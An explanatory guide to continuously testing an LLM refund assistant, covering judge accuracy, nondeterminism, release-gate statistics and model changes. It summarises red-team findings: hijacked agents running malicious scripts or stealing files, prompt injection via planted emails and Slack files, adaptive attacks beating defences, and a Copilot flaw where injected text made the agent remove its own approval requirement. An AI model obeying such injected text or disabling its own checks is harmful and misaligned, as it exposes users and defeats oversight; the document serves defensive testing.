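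That result shows that a flag from one judge is weak evidence of a successful attack. A second judge may not settle the matter, because for some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The result does not mean that judges perform at chance level in an ordinary test run, since the audit excluded every output that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

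### What can mislead or change a judge

The style of a reply can affect a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of the output raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberately manipulated outputs made some judges classify every harmful text as safe. The refund shop's judge could receive such text even if nobody targets the judge, for example if the assistant quotes a planted email that contains instructions. Style and manipulated text do not affect exact checks on payments.

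Automated attacks can also exploit a judge's errors by accident. One method in the audit, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, at least one false alarm is likely. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

A judge's verdicts can change when the deployer updates the model behind it. In Im's comparison, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the number of correct conversations that the judge marked as failures from 1 to 11 of 55. A deployer that made this change would see its failure rate rise even though its assistant had not changed. The deployer has to record the judge's version with each result, and run the old and new judges on the same stored outputs before switching.

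Running the same judge twice catches few of its errors, because it tends to repeat them. Im's main judge gave the same verdict on a repeat run 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of conversations.

Some errors occur because the judge receives incomplete input. Im also tested a model that reviewed each database change before the agent made it, but this reviewer received only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one case an order's status began at character 950, so the reviewer could not confirm it and rejected a valid request. Other failures, such as slow responses and routing errors, do not appear in the text. These explain much of the disagreement between the judge and the release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026).

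Labelled examples can make a judge more accurate. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), showing model judges human annotations for the same prompt raised their average agreement with expert labels on privacy leaks from 0.45 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suits regression tests well, because they reuse the same prompts with every build and the shop can store people's verdicts with those prompts.

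### Correcting the observed failure rate

If a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the failure rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, p the rate the judge reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the real failures, and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable replies. Together these make up the observed rate:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

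Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The correction requires the judge to do better than guessing, meaning Se + Sp must be greater than 1.

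Suppose the refund shop's judge flags 6% of replies and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Then

θ = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%.

In 1,000 replies, that means about 34 failures, of which the judge catches 31. It also flags 29 of the 966 acceptable replies. Although the judge correctly passes 97% of acceptable replies, nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms because acceptable replies are so much more common than failures.

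The next table shows what the same judge would report at other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 7% |

If a team cut its true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the rate observed by the judge would drop only from 3.9% to 3.1%. Above a true failure rate of about 23%, the judge's misses outnumber its false alarms, so the observed rate is too low.

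The correction adjusts the total but does not identify which verdicts are wrong. Someone has to read the replies to find those. People can read all 60 flagged replies and remove the false alarms. The three or four missed failures are among the 940 replies that passed, so people should read a sample of those too.

### Estimating the two rates from a labelled sample

A team can estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, in which GPT-5.4 classified 164 human-labelled pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%.

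The shop would use "failure" in place of "similar". Ordinary test runs may produce too few real failures for the labelled sample, but the shop can produce more by deleting rules from a test copy of the assistant. Lee and colleagues show that the sample can contain a different share of failures from the test run, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

The sample also has to be large enough. If people label 100 acceptable replies and the judge wrongly flags three, its estimated specificity is 97%. But its real false-alarm rate could easily be 6%, in which case false alarms alone would explain the whole observed failure rate. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate, where n is the number of test replies, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled acceptable replies:

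variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 1,000 test replies and 100 labelled replies of each type, the shop's estimated failure rate of 3.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. Unlimited test replies would reduce the margin only to 3.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Keeping 1,000 test replies but labelling 1,000 acceptable replies instead of 100 would reduce it to about 2.1 points. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into acceptable replies.

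For a single build, the shop might do better to label a random sample by hand and count the failures. At these error rates, that gives a slightly more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to calibrate the judge. The judge saves work when the shop can reuse the judge's error rates for many builds.

Reusing a judge's error rates is risky when the application changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated J, the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1, for judges marking two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, compared with 0.87 for the shop's judge. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. Using one model's error rates for both models could make the better one appear worse with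 high confidence.

After it changes the base model, the shop should therefore label a new sample that includes outputs from both its own attacks and ordinary conversations. If J is low or differs clearly between versions, a more elaborate formula will not make the comparison reliable, and people will have to judge more of the replies.

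## From repeated runs to a release decision

A test run shows whether one reply passes, but the shop has to decide whether to release a build that will serve thousands of customers and may answer the same request differently each time. It therefore has to run its tests repeatedly, and it needs a rule for turning the pass and fail counts into a decision.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

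At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of text, and the application normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different token can lead to a different sentence or tool call. Lowering the temperature setting makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

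A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

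The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 becomes 1,250, losing 3.4. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. This showed that the main problem is not the one commonly given, that the processor does many additions in parallel and their order depends on which finishes first.

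A model's output can vary with the number of other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up and orders its additions. A busy server can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also matter, especially for reasoning models, whose long chains of thought allow an early difference to grow.

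Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang and vLLM, two open programs for running models on servers, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode as building on the Thinking Machines work.

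These modes still slow servers considerably, and they do not always work. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that required determinism cut the total to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch and other server conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups tested in vLLM and SGLang matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches under every kind of variation. A mismatch in the scores may not change any words, so this test is stricter than most deployers need.

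Deterministic serving may soon become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that server load alone changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system removes the effect of the batch and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

A shop that rents its model cannot install any of this on the provider's servers. Some providers let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. But Microsoft's documentation page *reproducible output* warns that replies may still vary when the seed and the server's reported configuration are the same. Customers also may not be able to set the temperature to zero. For example, Anthropic returns an error if they change the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

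Temperature zero is also not necessarily the right setting for a test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models with two agent programs on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each configuration. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. If the shop's assistant runs at temperature 1, a test at zero measures a different configuration. Scores varied even at temperature zero. Across all configurations, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

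The judge can also add variation. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten, which lowered measured success by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, which is a good reason to fix the judge's temperature where the provider allows it.

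### What a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack works 2% of the time, the probability that 25 attempts all fail is 0.98^25, or about 60%. An assistant that pays a fraudster one time in 50 would therefore pass all 25 trials more often than not.

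The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of missing a 2% attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% |
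| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically none |

If an attack fails in all 60 trials, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that it works less than about 5% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the attack does and how often someone can try it. If an attack works 2% of the time, a fraudster who opens 25 chats has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment.

Comparing two builds takes many more trials, because chance affects both counts. Suppose the old build makes a false promise in 2% of conversations, and the shop wants to notice if the new one does so in 5%. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of trials per build is roughly

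n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, this comes to about 585, and a slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 590. If the shop only wants to know whether the new build is worse, about 460 are enough. If it already has thousands of trials of the old build, the new one needs only about 250, provided the attacks and the judge have stayed the same.

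Chance can also block sound builds if the gate requires all of the shop's 200 tests to pass. Even if each test passes 99.5% of the time, the gate blocks about 63% of sound builds. Each test would have to fail less than once in 3,900 runs for 95% of sound builds to pass.

The shop could instead tolerate up to three failures, which would block only about 2% of sound builds. It could also use another common remedy, rerunning each failed test and counting it only if it fails again, which would block about 0.5%. But rerunning can hide successful attacks. If an attack works 20% of the time, the first run has a 20% chance of revealing it, and requiring it to work twice in a row cuts this to 4%. Retries make sense when a test has an honest customer ask for a refund and the assistant sometimes phrases its answer badly. A payment to the wrong person should count the first time, because it is a serious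 failure even if the attack doesn't work again.

### Why attack trials are rarely independent

All these calculations assume independent trials, but attacks made from templates are not independent. If the refund assistant rejects a false claim that an employee granted an extension, it will probably reject the same claim in capital letters, so testing ten versions of one story provides much less information than testing ten different stories.

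Suppose the shop's 60 clean trials came from six base cases combined with ten templates. If the templates made no difference at all, the shop would really have only six independent results, and the upper bound would be 39% instead of 4.9%. The truth lies somewhere between these figures. Survey statisticians use a correction for data that comes in groups like this. With m prompts per group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of trials is

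total / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Goh and colleagues made 33,600 templated prompts, 21 from each basic prompt. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same basic prompt, the full set would carry about as much information as 3,055 independent prompts. The shop can estimate its own correlation from stored results. A simpler precaution is to count how many base cases failed at least once and use the number of base cases as the sample size.

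Repeating a single prompt can also miss a weakness, because the same average attack success rate of 2% can come from very different assistants. In one, every attack works one time in 50, while in another, one attack in 50 works every time and the rest never do. Running one randomly chosen attack 25 times would expose the first weakness about 40% of the time but the second only 2% of the time. Running 25 different attacks once each would expose either weakness about 40% of the time. If the shop can run only a fixed number of trials, it should try different attacks first, then repeat those that are most serious or have come close to working.

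Conditions outside the test suite can also affect many trials at once. Trials from one quiet hour run under similar server conditions, so spreading the runs over a day or two before an important release helps the shop.

### The US study of agent hijacking

Repeated attempts and new attacks both raised the success rates of agent hijacking in a US government study from January 2025. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiments used the AgentDojo benchmark, in which CAISI repaired some faulty scenarios and added more dangerous attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or copying all of a user's cloud files.

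The strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's chat, banking and travel environments without being adapted.

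In a second experiment, CAISI took five attack goals and tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A formula that assumes every attempt has the same independent 57% chance would have wrongly predicted at least one success in 25 attempts almost every time. Some combinations of task and attack must therefore have been much harder than others, and the 24 extra attempts achieved little for those.

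The 57% average also hid differences between goals. According to NIST, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and would have given an attacker a way into the user's computer. A longer sequence that stole files, deleted them and sent a ransom demand worked less often but would have done severe damage. The average gave a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as either of these. A release gate based on such an average could approve a build that sent fewer harmless emails but ran more malicious scripts.

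The model is two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But in Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1, extra attempts and a stronger automated attacker both still raised attack success rates.

An attack that works on a robust model is usually more useful to keep than one that works only on a weak model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers the contest in which people tried to hijack 13 models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. A team that collected its attacks by testing a weak model could therefore get misleadingly clean results from a stronger one.

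### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano gives a rare account of a release gate in regular use. The application was a marketing assistant with eight specialised agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used only inside the company. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, each change to the main code triggered a test run, and the suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The gate used five measures:

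| Measure | Required | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | at least 90% | 100% throughout |
| Response time that 95% of replies stay within | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers with a source, where one is needed | at least 80% | 50–100% |

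A build that met all five requirements was promoted. If any score fell below 70% of its requirement, the gate ordered a rollback, so the limit for sources was 56%. Anything in between was put on hold for people to examine. (Anyone who copies the printed pseudocode should correct it first. It treats every measure as better when higher, and would reject builds for responding quickly.)

The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed a source had one. By the third run the figure was 100%, and it stayed at or above 86% after that. The gate put no build on hold, so the study provides no evidence about how well people handle borderline cases.

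Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the measure for sources, all 38 builds would have passed, while removing the safety measure would have changed no decisions. The safety score was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and 96% in all eight with 106. Either the assistant's safety stayed constant while developers kept changing the assistant, or the measure was too insensitive to detect a difference. The study contains no example of the gate catching a security regression.

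It shows that an automatic gate can detect a serious fault that conventional tests do not, since the missing sources did not break any code. But the evidence for the gate's accuracy is partly circular. The two "severe failures" that simpler gates would have missed are the two builds that the full gate rejected. Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a later rollback, but rollback decisions depended on the same gate, and there were no outside customers to complain. A stronger test would have planted known faults in some builds and counted how many the gate stopped.

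The low agreement between the gate and other judges is another reason for caution. Two people and a model judge examined 60 test cases, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.13 between the model judge and the gate's verdicts, 0.17 and 0.00 between the two people and the gate, and 0.36 between the two people.

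The model judge accepted 13 of the 20 failed cases, but all 13 had failed for slowness or routing errors, which do not show in the text. More worryingly, the judge rejected nine of the 40 passed cases for faults such as cut-off replies and invented product features. It may have been wrong about some of these, but if anything like 9 in 40 of the replies the gate passes are bad, the gate cannot support a reported task success of 98%.

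The running times are encouraging. Each run went through its scenarios once, one after another. The median run took just under seven minutes, and each additional scenario added about six seconds. At the median of 4.7 seconds per test, 590 trials would take about 46 minutes. Running all 200 of the shop's tests 25 times would take six and a half hours, which is feasible overnight but not after every edited line. Parallel runs would be faster, if the provider's usage limits allow them.

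### Three kinds of gate rule

No established method turns varying results into a release decision. Huo and colleagues find that there is still no comprehensive framework for handling variation across prompts, models, tools and outside systems. Most release gates use one or more of three rules.

| Rule | Blocks a build when | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | A score is below a fixed mark | Minimum standards of service | Ignores a decline that stays above the mark |
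| No worse than the last release | It may be worse by more than a set margin | Quality that customers already rely on | Needs many trials, and small declines add up |
| Zero tolerance | A named outcome occurs even once | Wrong payments and leaked data | A clean result may only mean too few trials |

Absolute thresholds are easy to explain and don't require rerunning the old build, but choosing one is difficult. Goh and colleagues decline to recommend a general threshold for safety, because acceptable risk differs between organisations, and suggest using the first results as a baseline. The team also has to decide whether the observed score must reach the threshold or whether the true pass rate must be likely to reach it. An assistant that passes 192 of 200 independent trials scores 96%, but its true pass rate could be as low as 92%. It would meet a 95% threshold under the first rule but not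 under the second.

In Maiorano's results, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5% between two consecutive runs of 106 scenarios each, or from three failures to nine. Both scores were far above the absolute threshold of 80%, so the gate promoted both builds. A comparison with the previous run would have flagged the drop, but it could not have established that the second build was worse. If the scenarios are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

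How a comparison treats such uncertainty matters more than which statistical formula it uses. If a gate blocks a new build only when it is significantly worse than the old one, a worse build can pass for lack of evidence, and this is more likely the fewer trials a team runs. For example, if an attack never worked in 25 trials of the old build and worked three times in 25 trials of the new one, the difference would not be statistically significant, and the gate would release the new build even though the attack had worked in 12% of its trials.

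The alternative is to require evidence that the new build is not much worse than the old one. The team sets a margin, such as three percentage points, and releases the build only if the data rule out a larger decline. Too few trials then block the release, so the team has a reason to run enough of them. If both builds have a true failure rate of 2%, about 270 trials of each give an 80% chance of passing this test. That many trials is manageable for a refund assistant, but not for an agent that works for an hour on every task.

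*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the trials are not enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. This is more accurate than forcing every result into pass or fail, but the pipeline still needs a rule for what to do next. It can run more trials up to a limit and then ask a person, or it can keep the old version.

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a gradual decline if each build is compared only with its predecessor. With a margin of three points, ten releases could lower a score by almost 30 points without any of them being blocked. The shop should therefore also compare each build with a fixed older version, or combine the comparison with an absolute threshold. Checking too many measures can also cause frequent false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 64% of unchanged builds would trigger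 at least one.

A zero-tolerance rule blocks a build after a single failure, so it needs no statistical comparison. If the refund tool's log shows one payment to the wrong person, that outcome is possible. But the rule only works with exact checks. A model judge that wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies would raise about six false alarms in 200 trials, so the rule would block nearly every build.

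The rule also gives a team a reason to run fewer trials, because fewer trials make it less likely to see the forbidden outcome. The team therefore has to fix the number of trials and the range of attacks in advance. Blocking a build does not help customers if the live version has the same fault. When a zero-tolerance test fails, the shop should immediately run the same attack against the live version, and switch off the refund tool if the attack works there too.

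### Stopping early and keeping costs down

Fixed numbers of trials waste money when the answer is obvious early. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points with 90% power takes about 100 trials per scenario. This is about right if the old pass rate is 90% and already known. If the team also has to measure the old build, it needs more than 200 trials of each build. If a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, a single check of 50 scenarios at 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simpler applications are much cheaper to test. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials of five models cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, 590 trials would cost the shop about $18.

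A sequential test reduces the number of trials by checking the evidence after each one. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the method, which compares two possible failure rates, say 2% and 5%. Each failure adds the logarithm of 0.05/0.02, about 0.92, to a running total, and each pass adds the logarithm of 0.95/0.98, about −0.03. The test blocks the build when the total reaches 2.77 and releases it when the total falls to −1.56. These thresholds are set for a 5% risk of blocking a build that fails 2% of the time and a 20% risk of releasing one that fails 5% of the time.

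A build with no failures would pass after 51 trials. One with four failures in its first 32 trials would be blocked. On average the test needs about 110 to 120 trials, compared with about 190 for a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates. Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, 78%, across three simulated kinds of agent work. Testers have to set the limits of 2.77 and −1.56 beforehand. Running more trials until the result happens to look good, which isn't a sequential test, will eventually approve almost any build.

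The refund shop could combine the three rules in one gate:

- For payments to the wrong person, payments over the limit and leaked addresses, it runs 300 trials spread over as many different attacks as it has. Exact checks examine the logs, and one failure blocks the build.
- For honest customers with valid claims, at least 95% must get their money, and the data must rule out a decline of more than three points from the last release.
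- For false promises, it uses the sequential test with limits of 2% and 5%, and a person reads every reply that the judge flags before the reply counts as a failure.

If the second or third measure is still inconclusive after 600 trials, the old version stays in place until a staff member has read the failures and decided whether to release the new one. This exception does not apply to the first measure. Even so, 300 clean trials would show that the rate of wrong payments is below about 1% only if the attacks were independent, and only for attacks like those the shop had thought to include.

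## Which changes call for a new test

In ordinary continuous integration, a test run starts when someone saves a change to the shared repository. For the refund assistant, this covers edits to the system prompt, the tool code and the filters, but not an email that enters the index, a permission that an administrator changes in a web console, or a model that the provider replaces on its own servers. Continuous testing therefore also needs scheduled runs, and most deployers watch live traffic as well.

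| Activity | Starts when | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered run | Someone changes a file in the repository | Faults in the team's own edits, before customers meet them | Changes made anywhere else |
| Scheduled run | The clock says so | Changes by the provider, new documents, altered permissions | Anything that happens between runs, and attacks nobody has written |
| Live monitoring | A real conversation takes place | Requests and attacks nobody thought of | Faults that no customer or attacker has yet hit |

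When a scheduled run fails, the team may not know what has changed since the last run that passed. It can narrow the search by saving the model version, system prompt, tool definitions, permissions and a list of indexed documents with every run, then comparing the records from those two runs.

### When the model changes

Deployers can usually name an exact model version in their requests. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed, so naming the version removes one source of change, but only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent notices from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google give these terms for 2026:

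| Provider | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60, ending on 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants; previews may get about 2 weeks | Fail |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with retirement normally 18 months after launch | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's settings |
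| Google (Gemini API) | Varies. Gemini 3.7 Flash got no earlier warning in the release notes | Often go to a newer model |

Providers do not always give the notice their terms state. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October that they would shut down on 14 January. Amazon and Google set their own dates for Claude on Bedrock and on Google's managed service, so Anthropic's dates do not apply there.

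For a tester, it is better that a request for a retired model fails than that the provider sends it to another model, because everybody notices a failure. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A shop that had tested 3.7 and named it in its code was then running a model it had never tested. On 18 September Google said that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists that notice under 2 November, and from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to 3.8 Flash. On its cloud platform, Google typically returns an error for a retired model instead. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are riskier still, because Google moves them to a new model without retiring the old one.

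Microsoft lets customers choose to upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade when their current version retires, or never upgrade, in which case the application stops working on the retirement date. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard regional deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers could try GPT-5.1 beforehand on Microsoft's global service, but not in a standard regional deployment, because it had not been available in that form until then.

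Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk applications, upgrades at retirement for important ones, and upgrades to each new default for the rest. The refund assistant pays out money, so it belongs in the high-risk group. If the shop misses the upgrade deadline, customers will have to wait for staff, which is inconvenient but safer than giving an untested model access to the refund tool.

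A newer model can do worse on the tests that matter to an application. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported on about 1,000 simulated tests by SplxAI, a security company, in which GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than the older GPT-4o. According to SplxAI, GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions closely but handles vague ones badly, and nobody can list everything an assistant should not do. If that is right, a system prompt refined over months for one model may have gaps when used with another. SplxAI sells such tests, but in Anthropic's own browser tests without safeguards, Fable 5.1 also did worse than Sonnet 5, which is two months older.

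A deployer has to run its own tests on both models to find out whether an upgrade makes its application less safe. These cases don't show that upgrades usually do. Some declines are hard to see in ordinary error logs. Microsoft's migration advice, as summarised by news.baeke.info (2026), lists longer and more hedged summaries, missing data fields and reordered tool calls, all of which can appear while error rates stay flat.

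Providers can remove settings as well as models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. Testing tools change too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November and directed customers to Promptfoo. A platform can also change halfway through a test, as the one that Changi Airport's chatbot runs on did.

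### When the deployer's own parts change

The best-known failure after a change of instructions involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler in replies to users. xAI apologized four days later and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had brought old instructions back into use. xAI said the language model itself had not changed. The update was live for about 16 hours.

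xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing the effect. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. Among extremist posts, that second line led it to produce more of the same. This is xAI's own account, which outsiders could not check, and the company had also published a prompt days earlier that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Either way the fault lay in text that a deployer can edit in a minute. A stored test would have needed a hostile thread as its starting data to reveal it, because polite questions would have given Grok no ugly tone to copy.

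An edit to the system prompt triggers a test only if the prompt is in the repository. Until 30 November, OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, where someone could edit the assistant's instructions without changing the application's code. OpenAI now tells customers to move these prompts into their code, which also makes such edits much easier to test.

In an application that uses retrieval, the content can change every few minutes, and the kinds of content can change too. PromptArmor ran its attack on Slack AI before 14 August 2024, when Slack began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages, so its results were out of date before it published them. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that instructions hidden in an uploaded file would also work, but it had not tested this. If they did, the attacker would no longer need an account, only an employee who uploaded the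 file. The refund shop should do a full run when it adds a new source, such as scanned letters, while individual emails have to wait for the nightly run.

The search component can change even if the documents don't. It relies on an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Google announced on 3 December 2025 that it would shut down one such model, text-embedding-004, six weeks later. Lists from different embedding models are generally not comparable, so anyone who used text-embedding-004 had to rebuild the index with another model, and the same question could then retrieve different emails.

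Changing an agent's tools can break the tests as well as the application. On 17 September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes code and manages files, and shut down the old one 18 days later. The tool for writing files got a new name and new parameters, and the agent gained two search tools. Google reported no failures, but suppose a deployer's test fails the agent whenever the log contains a call to "write_file" on a protected folder. After the update, that name never appears in the log, so the agent passes even if it writes to that folder. After each change to a tool, the deployer should deliberately make one forbidden call and confirm that the test detects it.

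Permissions are often stored in settings that people don't think of as code. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported. Copilot normally asked before running a command, but it could also edit the settings file that controlled whether it had to ask. Injected text could therefore make it remove the approval requirement and run commands without asking. A test of Copilot under its original permissions would no longer have applied once the agent changed them. For the refund shop, raising the limit from €100 to €500 means changing one number, but a wrong refund could then cost up to five times as much. That change deserves a full test run even if the assistant's replies stay the same.

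Configurations can now change within a conversation too. Since 3 December, Google's Gemini API has let an application send new instructions and add or remove tools partway through a chat. If the shop used this to add the refund tool only after a customer had logged in, its tests would have to cover the chat before and after the tool was added, including what an attacker said beforehand.

### Why a fixed suite loses value

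If nobody changes the refund assistant for six months and the provider keeps the model fixed, the stored tests should give much the same results throughout. The assistant may still have become less safe, because attackers have learned new ways to attack it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading results on known attacks can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three relied on the wording of the prompt, three on training the model against attacks, four on separate filters, and two on a hidden signal that the attacker was not supposed to know. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero.

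Nasr and colleagues then attacked each defence with methods that adapt to it. Each method repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. They used four versions: one based on the model's internal gradients, one that trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, one that searched through mutations of earlier attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. They checked the successes by hand because an automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge.

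The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that reword the prompt had let through as little as 1% of the stored attacks in AgentDojo, but adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

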